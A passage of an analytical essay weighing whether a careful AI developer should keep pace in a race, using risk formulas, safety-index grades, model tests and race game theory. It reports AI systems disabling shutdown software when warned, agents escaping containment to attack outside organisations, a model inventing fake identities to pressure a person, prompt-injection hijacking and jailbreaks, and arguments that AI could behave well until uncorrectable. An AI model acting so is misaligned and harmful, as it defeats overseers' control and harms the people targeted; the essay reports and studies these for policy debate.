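The left side is the extra chance that the careful developer is first, multiplied by how much safer it is. The right side is the harm from the extra competition, including any from the system arriving sooner.

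With invented values of p = 0.5, p₀ = 0.1, qC = 0.10 and qR = 0.30, the risk is 28% if the careful developer cedes the lead and 20% plus a if it keeps pace. The left side of the condition is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the argument fails if the added competition raises the risk by more than eight percentage points.

The limit changes a good deal with the assumptions. These figures are invented too.

| Case | p | p₀ | qC | qR | Added risk at which the argument fails |
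|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 8 points |
| Much more dangerous rival | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 20 points |
| Careful developer unlikely to win | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 2 points |
| Misalignment easy to avoid | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.8 points |
| Misalignment very hard to avoid | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 2 points |

In the last two rows, the developer's care probably makes little difference. If misalignment is easy to avoid, even a careless developer will probably avoid it, and if it is very hard to avoid, even a careful one will probably fail. Keeping pace for the sake of safety makes most sense in between, where care makes a large difference. Experts disagree about how hard misalignment is to avoid. Karnofsky cites in Cold Takes an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. Some respondents put the chance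 that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future below 5%, and others above 95%.

With more than one rival, qR must be the average risk of the developers that would take the careful one's place, weighted by how much each of them gains. Leakage in the steelworks example similarly depended on how dirty the replacement was. Suppose that when the careful developer cedes the lead, 30 of the 40 percentage points it gives up go to a rival with a risk of 0.12 and only 10 go to one with a risk of 0.30. The benefit of keeping pace then falls from 8 points to 2.6. Anthropic's warning about the developers with the weakest protections applies only if those developers are close enough to the front to benefit.

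The condition also assumes that premise 1 is true. If ceding the lead gave the world a 10% chance of avoiding the dangerous system, for example through regulation, the risk after ceding would be 25.2% instead of 28%, and keeping pace could add at most 5.2 points of risk before it became the worse choice. If that chance were above about 29%, keeping pace would be the worse choice even if it added no risk.

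Influence enters the model as a reduction in the rival's risk. If keeping pace lowers qR by r, the condition becomes

(p − p₀) × (qR − qC) + (1 − p) × r > a

In the first example, an r of 0.04 raises the limit from 8 points to 10. A developer with no chance of being first could still do good if r were larger than a. But r includes only the influence that the developer would lose by giving up the lead. Since Amodei believes that his strategy works to some extent even for a company that is not in the lead, r is smaller than the company's total influence.

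If the two developers also differ in what they would do with the technology, the calculation uses the gap in their expected outcomes instead of the gap in risk. Developers A and B in the earlier table were equally safe, but their expected outcomes were 0.80 and 0.32. With the same p and p₀, keeping pace is worth 0.4 × 0.48, or about 0.19 on that scale. This is why arguments about authoritarian rivals can seem to justify a lot of extra competition.

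### "If I do not, someone worse will"

Arms dealers and weapons scientists have long used a similar excuse. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (published in Polish as Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if nobody in the country did this research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he turns it down. Glover observes that a hired killer or a torturer could say the same.

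Most people find the excuse unconvincing, but anyone who judges acts by their results will find it hard to refute. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the paper, Glover accepts that an act is not wrong if it really makes no difference. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes how such an ethics then seems unable to condemn any single act in a group of acts that together do serious harm.

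One reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover doubts that this helps. Once all the relevant facts are included, the question is what would happen if every scientist took such a job when an equally good replacement was waiting, and the answer is still that nothing would change. In his interview, Karnofsky similarly agrees that the test works for littering but denies that it applies to the AI race, because his decision has little connection with those of people who do not share his fears.

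Glover prefers to look for effects that the excuse leaves out. The scientist could do something more useful elsewhere. Taking the job makes the work more respectable among his colleagues, and refusing it on principle lets him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Refusals can also build on one another, in what Glover calls a spiral, much as a small party gains votes once people believe it can win. Amodei's account of recruitment depends on the same kind of social pressure, but he expects to create it by taking part.

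Small contributions count too. Glover imagines 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No single bandit noticeably harms anyone, but together they leave the whole village hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By this reasoning, a developer that speeds up the race only slightly still has to include its share in a.

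The scientist says that a replacement would be just as bad, but the careful developer says that a replacement would be worse. Glover comes close to the developer's claim when he imagines the scientist taking the job and working as slowly as possible so that the research suffers. But a frontier developer cannot limit the damage that way, because it has to work about as fast as its rivals to stay near the front.

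Glover discusses a closer parallel, a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams. A traveller arrives in a South American town as soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. If he shoots one of them, the others will go free. Williams thinks it is not obvious that he should, because people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, and someone who treats his own deepest moral feelings as mere discomfort loses his integrity. Glover replies that people sometimes have good reason to overrule their feelings, as when an atheist still feels guilty about missing church. Glover would admire a traveller who could not bring himself to shoot, but not one who let nineteen more people die because he had read an article about integrity.

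On Glover's view, then, a careful developer may take part if doing so really lowers the risk. But the developer has to judge for itself whether it does. Glover considers the objection that most people are inclined to favour their own interests, so widespread belief in his view would have terrible results. This objection is hard for AI developers to escape. If three of them each believe that they are the most careful, at least two are wrong, but all three have the same reason to keep pace. The race then speeds up, while every developer in it believes that it is making the race safer.

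### Risk without consent

Even a developer that has judged correctly would be putting billions of people at risk without asking them. In Williams's original story, the captives beg the traveller to accept the offer, but the public has made no such request of AI developers.

The developer can answer that keeping pace leaves everyone better off. If the numbers in the first example are right and the added competition raises the risk by less than eight points, each person faces a lower risk than if the careful developer had ceded the lead. Most people would plausibly agree to that if asked, just as an unconscious patient would probably agree to an operation.

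But the comparison takes the rival's behaviour as given, and the rival has no right to impose a 30% risk either. Suppose a drunk man is about to drive a full bus, and the only way to stop him is for an exhausted man to drive instead. The exhausted man may be right to drive. He should still tell the passengers that he is exhausted, pull over as soon as he safely can, and let a rested driver take over if one appears, and he should not sell tickets for the next trip.

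It also matters that the developer estimates every term in the condition and profits if the answer favours keeping pace. Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes its reasoning on whether the benefits of its models to the world justify their risks, and aims to have outside experts review it. The company says it would probably be better for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. Outside review makes the estimates more trustworthy, but it does not give the public a say in how much risk is acceptable.

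The argument can therefore excuse a developer for taking part in a race it cannot stop, but it does not give the developer general permission to impose the risk. The excuse no longer holds once there is a realistic way to slow everyone down. Favaro and Clark accept something like this when they write that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A developer that relied on the excuse while lobbying against industry-wide rules would be helping to make premise 1 true.

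## How far developers differ in safety

Premise 2 of the argument for keeping pace is that developers differ materially in how risky their systems would be. Nobody can measure that risk directly, because no AI system has yet caused a global catastrophe. But outsiders can compare companies' security, testing before release, published safety policies, and the behaviour of their finished models.

Security is the hardest of these to judge, since a company that described its defences in detail would help thieves. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, believes that AI companies protect their models so weakly that the most capable attackers could easily steal them. If he is right, the leading companies differ little in security, at least against a determined state.

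Safety testing is easier to compare when companies publish the results. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports on a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the models, and only nine had results available by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models.

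### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition came out in July. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It asked seven experts on AI and its governance to assess nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades on the American scale, from 4 points for an A to 0 for an F.

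| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C+ | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
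| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Existential safety, which covers a company's preparations for the most extreme risks, is the area closest to premise 2, and it was the weakest across the industry. Reviewers called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate". They also questioned the industry's reliance on looking inside models and reading their written reasoning for signs of trouble, because detecting a problem does not prevent it.

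Overall scores differ a lot between the top and bottom of the table, but much less among the top companies. The smaller differences matter more here because OpenAI and Google DeepMind would be much better placed than Mistral to benefit if Anthropic ceded the lead. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both score within 0.65 points of Anthropic, and OpenAI matches Anthropic's grade for existential safety.

The index also rewards openness. Ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing, and only four concern existential safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey. They took the bottom four places, perhaps because outsiders could not see their precautions or because they had few to report. Mistral, which releases open-weight models, objected that the framework did not suit its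 approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The Future of Life Institute itself attributes the ratings of the three Chinese companies largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own initiative.

### Tests of Chinese models

Tests of finished models avoid some of these problems, because a company cannot raise its score by writing a better policy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, has tested several Chinese models. The largest safety gap appears in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

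One test covered agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on frontier American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and passed on users' passwords. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that the model does not refuse it. The same DeepSeek model then answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

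Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce, presented these results as a national victory, saying they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Eric Hartford, a developer of AI models, called the evaluation a political attack on open research. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he complains that some of the tests were private, so nobody else can repeat them, and that CAISI left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama, which might have done just as badly. Hartford has an interest in the matter because he makes models without safeguards, and he overlooks that one of the American models tested, gpt-oss, was also open-weight. But he does not dispute that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak. He attributes this to DeepSeek spending less on safety training, which supports premise 2.

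Later results are more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Against attacks that CAISI's software adapted to each model, it held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even with a jailbreak, but never refused to develop working attacks on software when the request stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

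UK AISI and CAISI (2026), in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, tested Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests. It was less capable than the leading American models, reaching step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step break-in, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results do not show which company's product would have refused more often.

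CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models on its own servers and used the American models through online services. In the safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, the American models kept whatever classifiers their developers normally use. This is a reasonable comparison for misuse, because a criminal can also download an open-weight model and run it without extra protection. It is weaker evidence of how carefully GLM-5.2's Chinese developer would run a more powerful system in its own data centre. A model's willingness to obey a criminal also doesn't show whether it would pursue goals of its own.

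A Chinese group, Fangcun AI, tested behaviour closer to loss of control. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes 34 evaluations that Fangcun ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, compared with 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. It did better than DeepSeek's earlier V4 models in several tests, but it often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave worse in ordinary use.

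Even a large safety gap between American and Chinese developers would add little to the argument for keeping pace if the Chinese developers were too far behind to develop advanced AI first. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in spring 2026. A pause of a few months by one American company would mostly help its American rivals, while a year-long pause by all American companies could let a Chinese company catch up.

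### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI systems from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, the four companies with the highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, acted on outside computers without authorisation. The institute had stopped collecting evidence for the index on 3 June, before the companies disclosed any of these incidents.

OpenAI's case was the largest. In July, about 700 of its agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Nobody had told them to attack it, and they had worked around the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI later accepted that it could have responded sooner to warning signs in the preceding weeks. By late September it had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

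Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during security tests, Google's into three companies and Meta's into one. All three developers said that errors in setting up the tests had left the models connected to the internet. Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* reports that one outside firm, Irregular, ran the tests for both Google and Meta, and that its spokesperson traced Meta's case to a fault that Anthropic had already disclosed. Rivals that rely on the same supplier are likely to make some of the same mistakes, however careful they are otherwise.

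A faulty test explains why a model could reach a real company's computers, but not why it went on to break into them. In October, the Associated Press (2026) reported in a later version of the same timeline that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had invented fake identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious software. This happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic found it very hard to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was dealing with real people. The company says its newer models are less likely to do such things.

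These incidents weaken the idea that a good reputation for safety means reliable control. The companies with the most detailed safety policies did not always know what their agents were doing. OpenAI's agents broke through their containment, while the other companies' agents mostly did not have to. That difference is real, but it is little evidence of what the other agents would have done behind a working barrier.

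Counting incidents is a poor way to rank companies, because the count depends on how many agents each company runs and how hard it looks for them. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that in late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents. If one company has 10 serious incidents and publishes nine, while another has 30 and publishes three, the published counts would make the first look three times as dangerous as the second, although it had a third as many incidents.

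This matters most for comparisons with China. Chinese companies must report serious incidents to the authorities but do not have to tell the public. Colville examined their technical papers in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* and found agents that had misused network access and sometimes crashed the company's own systems. None of the papers reported a breakout from a properly secured environment or a security incident at another organisation. Either Chinese agents have caused less trouble or the public has not heard about it. American companies do not have to publish everything either, and Google disclosed its three cases only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

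### From grades to risk

A company that scores twice as high as another in the AI Safety Index is not necessarily half as likely to cause a catastrophe. The scores combine preparations for catastrophe with matters such as transparency and present-day harms, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that they do not certify how safely a company's models perform in use. Even a perfect measure of care would not translate directly into risk, because the effect of care depends on how difficult the problem is, as in the break-even examples.

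A simple model makes this clearer. Suppose that keeping control of the first system takes an amount of safety work D, which nobody knows in advance. A developer that does an amount x keeps control if x is at least D, and otherwise loses it. Its risk is the probability that the problem is harder than its efforts can handle:

q = P(D > x)

Let xC be the work done by the careful developer and xR the smaller amount done by its rival. The difference between their risks is then

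qR − qC = P(xR < D ≤ xC)

The careful developer's extra work makes a difference only if the careful developer would solve the problem and the rival would not. Suppose the careful developer does 30 units of work, the rival does 20, and the problem's difficulty, D, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range given.

| Range of D | Careful developer's risk | Rival's risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
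| 0 to 10 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 15 to 35 | 25% | 75% | 50 points |
| 0 to 100 | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| 50 to 100 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

In every row, the careful developer does 50% more work than its rival. This removes two-thirds of the risk in the second row, an eighth in the third, and none in the last. So a small difference in care could reduce the risk greatly, while even a large one could fail to reduce it at all.

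Safety work comes in different kinds. A company could publish excellent reports and monitor its models closely but still lack a method for giving them the goals it intends. More reporting and monitoring would not help in that case.

### Could any developer keep control?

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that present methods are nowhere near good enough. If anyone uses them to build AI far more capable than people, they expect it to escape human control and kill everyone. In the model above, their view means that D is far beyond what any company can do today and the difference between developers is close to zero.

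Their argument begins with an analogy between how companies make AI and how humans evolved. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Evolution favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, but it also left them with a taste for artificial sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Nobody could easily have predicted this from the original pressure to survive and reproduce. An AI system might similarly come to want things that nobody intended, and this might become apparent only once it had options it lacked in training.

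Testing may not reveal the problem in time, because a system that understands its situation could behave well while people can still correct it and act differently once they cannot. Engineers normally learn from failures, but the first failure of this kind might leave nobody able to try again. Even if better monitoring showed a company that its system had the wrong goals, the company would still need to know how to change them.

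Even a great deal of evidence that some companies behave better than others would not refute this argument. It is more vulnerable to a change in methods, because Yudkowsky and Soares make their claim about present techniques, and researchers could find better ones before anyone builds such a system. Companies hope that AI will help with this research. If it does, how much time and computing power a developer devotes to safety could begin to matter a great deal.

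In November 2026, Amodei argued for nearly the opposite view. He writes that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on choices and is not fixed like the odds in a dice roll. The right choices can make it very small, though never zero. He also expects well-built AI to help defend against AI that others have built carelessly. In that case, a careful developer reduces the risk from its own system and some of the risk from its rivals' systems.

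The test results give this view some support. DeepSeek's newer model behaved better than its predecessors in several tests, and GLM-5.2 resisted attacks that had worked on other models, so developers can evidently change how their systems behave. If misalignment turns out to be a set of faults that people can find and fix one at a time, like the causes of aviation accidents, the developer that finds more of them will have a safer system.

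Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, agrees that careless developers can make the risk much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superhuman AI, and says Amodei never explains why he thinks Anthropic can build it safely. Greenblatt makes a similar objection in his response to *The Adolescence of Technology*, arguing that recursive self-improvement could quickly make AI far more capable than people, and that evidence from today's models may then be a poor guide.

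The present differences in safety between companies are fairly well documented, at least for models that people can test. The main disagreement is over whether these differences will carry over to systems that could take control from humans. Amodei's case requires that they do. Yudkowsky and Soares think they will not, because the methods that produce good behaviour in weak systems will fail in strong ones.

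### A smaller gap in the break-even condition

Greenblatt's own estimate lies between these positions. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 20% even if Anthropic has a three-month lead, which he considers an optimistic assumption. He thinks a lead of two or three years would substantially lower the risk if the company spent it well on safety, but he does not expect Anthropic to have one. In his view, a developer's risk depends on how much time it has as well as how careful it is, so a company can become more dangerous if its lead shrinks, even if it remains just as careful.

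The break-even condition shows what this could mean for the argument for keeping pace. Keep the chances of being first from the earlier example, 50% with keeping pace and 10% without, but let qC be 0.20, as in Greenblatt's estimate, and suppose that the rival is only slightly worse, with a qR of 0.25. Greenblatt does not give a figure for a rival, so the second number is invented. The left side of the condition becomes

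0.4 × (0.25 − 0.20) = 0.02

The total risk is now 24.5% if the careful developer cedes the lead and 22.5% plus a if it keeps pace, where a is the risk from the added competition. Keeping pace is therefore the worse choice if a is more than two percentage points, compared with eight before.

Greenblatt also puts the overall chance of a misaligned AI takeover at around 40%. This estimate covers all the ways events might go, including those in which Anthropic is first with a shorter lead, so the gap between 20% and 40% does not measure how much safer Anthropic is than anyone else. If the rival's risk were 40%, the limit would again be eight points.

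With such a small gap, the case for keeping pace depends more on the other premises. Ceding the lead would now be the better choice if it gave the world just over an 8% chance of avoiding the dangerous system altogether, even if keeping pace added no competition. In the first example, that chance had to be about 29%. Influence on rivals also matters relatively more. If keeping pace lowers the rival's risk by four percentage points, the permissible added risk doubles from two points to four, and half of the benefit comes from making the rival safer rather than from the better chance of being first.

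## Whether caution survives competition

A careful developer that keeps pace is under constant pressure to be less careful. Premise 3 of the argument is that it will still be careful when it matters, which depends on why it is careful. Caution may be a trait of the people who run the company, and could then last through a close race. But it may instead result from the company's position, such as a large lead or precautions that have required little sacrifice so far, and could vanish when that position changes. Safety grades and tests of today's models don't reveal which kind of caution a company has, because both kinds of company would behave well until the pressure rose.

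### How the lead sets the level of safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model in which caution depends on position. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the AI first, and only that team's safety level affects the outcome, as in the rule X = x_w. If its safety level is s, the team succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds the rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care which team succeeds, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's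 success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth almost s − Δ to the runner-up. Staying behind is worth s × (1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s. The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as

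s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e)

which simplifies to

s ≤ Δ / e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ / e, or full safety if Δ / e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result without showing these steps.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4. If the leader tried 0.5, the runner-up would gain 0.3 by overtaking and only 0.25 by staying behind, so the leader would lose. At an enmity of 1, the same lead allows a safety level of only 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%.

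The formula Δ / e has no term for the leader's character. At an enmity of 1, a team's safety level is 0.6 when its lead is 0.6 and 0.1 when its lead is 0.1. A company could therefore be careful for years while it was well ahead, then become dangerous within months as a rival caught up, even if its staff and their beliefs stayed the same. This is a problem for the argument that careful developers should keep pace, because a developer that keeps pace without pulling ahead has little or no lead, which is where the model predicts the least safety.

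Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, which measures how bad it is to lose compared with how bad a disaster would be. If the teams differed, only the runner-up's enmity would count in the derivation. A team that dreads disaster has low enmity, which makes the world safer when that team is behind, because it is less tempted to overtake. If the runner-up is hostile, a leader that dreads disaster is no safer than any other leader.

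Enmity also depends on V, the worth of what a developer would do with the system. A runner-up that rates its own use of the system at 1 and the leader's at V has an enmity of 1 − V. A lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.33 if the runner-up puts the leader's V at 0.4, and full safety if it puts it at 0.9. So when two countries each become convinced that the other must not be first, whichever one is ahead has to take more risk.

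Knowledge also matters. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to teams with random capabilities between 0 and 1. For these teams, dropping all precautions raises a team's score as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if all capabilities are public |
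|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. A team in that position has to choose one level of safety for every race it might be in, while a team that knows it is barely ahead will cut its precautions to stay there. The risk also falls when capability matters more than recklessness in deciding who wins. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and public capabilities, the risk is 67% if capabilities range from 0 to 1 and 23% if they range from 0 to 4.

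These percentages are not forecasts. In the model, no law sets a minimum level of safety and every precaution slows a team down, whereas some real precautions make a product more reliable and easier to sell. The model also leaves out teams that would refuse on principle to go below a certain level of safety, since each team picks whatever level serves it best.

Suppose such a team leads by 0.2 and the runner-up has an enmity of 0.5. Under the scoring rule, if the leader insists on full safety, the runner-up can overtake it by lowering its own safety only to just under 0.8. The risk is then about 20%, compared with 60% if the leader had done what it took to win. If the leader insists on a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up wins at just under 0.3 and the risk rises to about 70%. The leader loses first place in both cases, but its caution makes the world safer only if it insists on a high enough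 level of safety. These figures also assume, optimistically, that the runner-up goes no faster than it must.

### When unsafe conduct spreads

Real developers copy what they see succeed rather than working out the best response to their rivals in one step. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of this kind. In each of many rounds, two developers choose whether to work safely. Unsafe work saves money and is faster than safe work by a factor of s. Each round brings a small benefit, most of which goes to the faster developer, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. A developer that always works unsafely loses everything with probability p, and one that does so half the time runs half that risk. A developer caught working unsafely loses that round's benefit.

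In the simulations, some developers always work safely, some never do, and some are conditionally safe, meaning that they start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Developers tend to switch to whichever strategy is earning more.

When the prize is large and close, the small benefits hardly matter. Let the prize be worth 1 per unit of time to a developer that wins it alone at normal speed. Two safe developers then get ½ each. Two unsafe ones finish s times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p, so each gets ½ × s × (1 − p). Both do better by being safe if

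p > 1 − 1/s

But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one wins the whole prize and leaves its rival with nothing. Against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe developer averages ¼ and an unsafe one ¾ × s × (1 − p). Safe conduct therefore spreads only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the risk is high enough that developers give up unsafe work on their own. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off if everyone worked safely, but unsafe work becomes the norm. Below 33%, developers are better off working unsafely even when everyone else does too.

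Conditional safety does not change this result. A developer that copies its rival falls behind in the first round, and matching the rival's speed afterwards cannot close the gap. Retaliation works much better in a long race, where the benefits of each round add up to more than the final prize. With p at 60%, unsafe developers dominate the short race in the simulations, while safe and conditionally safe developers dominate the long one. Developers may therefore become less cautious simply because they start to believe the finish is near.

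The limits are based only on the developers' own gains and losses. Han and colleagues find the same results when a setback also hurts the other racers, but their model includes nobody outside the race. A risk worth taking for the developers may therefore be far too high for the public.

The 2019 simulations also connect every developer to all the others. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead connects a few developers to many rivals and most to only a few. Unsafe conduct became less common, and in short races the best-connected developers were the most likely to act safely. When a small number of them were made permanently safe, many others became safe too. The benefit came from inequality between developers, since it almost disappeared on a regular grid, where all have the same number of connections, or when each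 developer's gains were divided by its number of connections. These networks had at least 100 members, so they are only a rough guide to a frontier with a handful of developers. But they suggest that one company's firm caution can spread if enough others compete with it and copy it.

### An experiment with people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a version of the 2019 model on human players. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the game. The average age was about 28, and 44% of those analysed were from South Africa. Each player represented a company racing against one anonymous competitor. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Players could see each other's past choices, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

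A player's earnings in each round, in units worth 2 pence, were as follows.

| Player's choice | If the rival chose Safe | If the rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, or £2, and players who tied split the prize. Only a winner could then suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

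In a race of average length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each at the lowest level of maximum risk, 27 at the middle level and 7 at the highest. So pairs in the two riskier groups would earn much more if both players chose Safe. But a player who stayed with Safe against a rival who chose Unsafe would earn only about 5 units.

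From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had wrongly predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%. A separate test of the players' taste for gambling did not predict their choices in the race either. The findings about competition come from analyses the researchers devised after these predictions had failed, so the findings need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

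The rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice. In a model that gave each factor a single average effect, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.3 times as high after the rival had chosen it. The effect of falling behind, calculated for each combination of moves by adding up the published coefficients, was less consistent. If both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 34% higher for each step a player was behind. At one step behind, a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it 57% of the time.

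| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe, per step behind |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | +34% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | +8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | −16% |
| Both Unsafe | −19% |

Players who had just chosen Unsafe were therefore somewhat less likely to choose it again if they were behind. Even the 34% figure is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance when the model leaves out the player's first move. The average effect of position across all situations is close to zero, so the paper's title overstates the findings.

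The evidence for caution as a trait was weak. Players who opened with Unsafe had about 24% to 34% higher odds of choosing it later, depending on the model. Reciprocity was a stronger pattern, as players tended to be as careful as their rival had just been. But the rival's choice may not have caused this, because both players were reacting to everything that had happened earlier in the race.

We can't safely infer from this experiment how a company would act. The players were strangers competing for a few pounds, with no colleagues, customers or regulators to answer to. The setback hit only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit the losers too, which gives real companies more reason to be careful. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much risk competition adds. The researchers also did not select players for their commitment to safety, as a careful company might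 when hiring.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-documented real test is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, published in September 2023, the company committed to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level of dangerous capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

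The promise had already been weakening, and Williams and Freund trace its exceptions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Both work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) but wrote in a personal capacity. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. Version 2, from October 2024, allowed this whenever a rival had passed, or would soon pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic will adopt some stronger safeguards only if other companies do so or it has a clear lead. The policy has moved closer to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team's safety depends on how far ahead it is.

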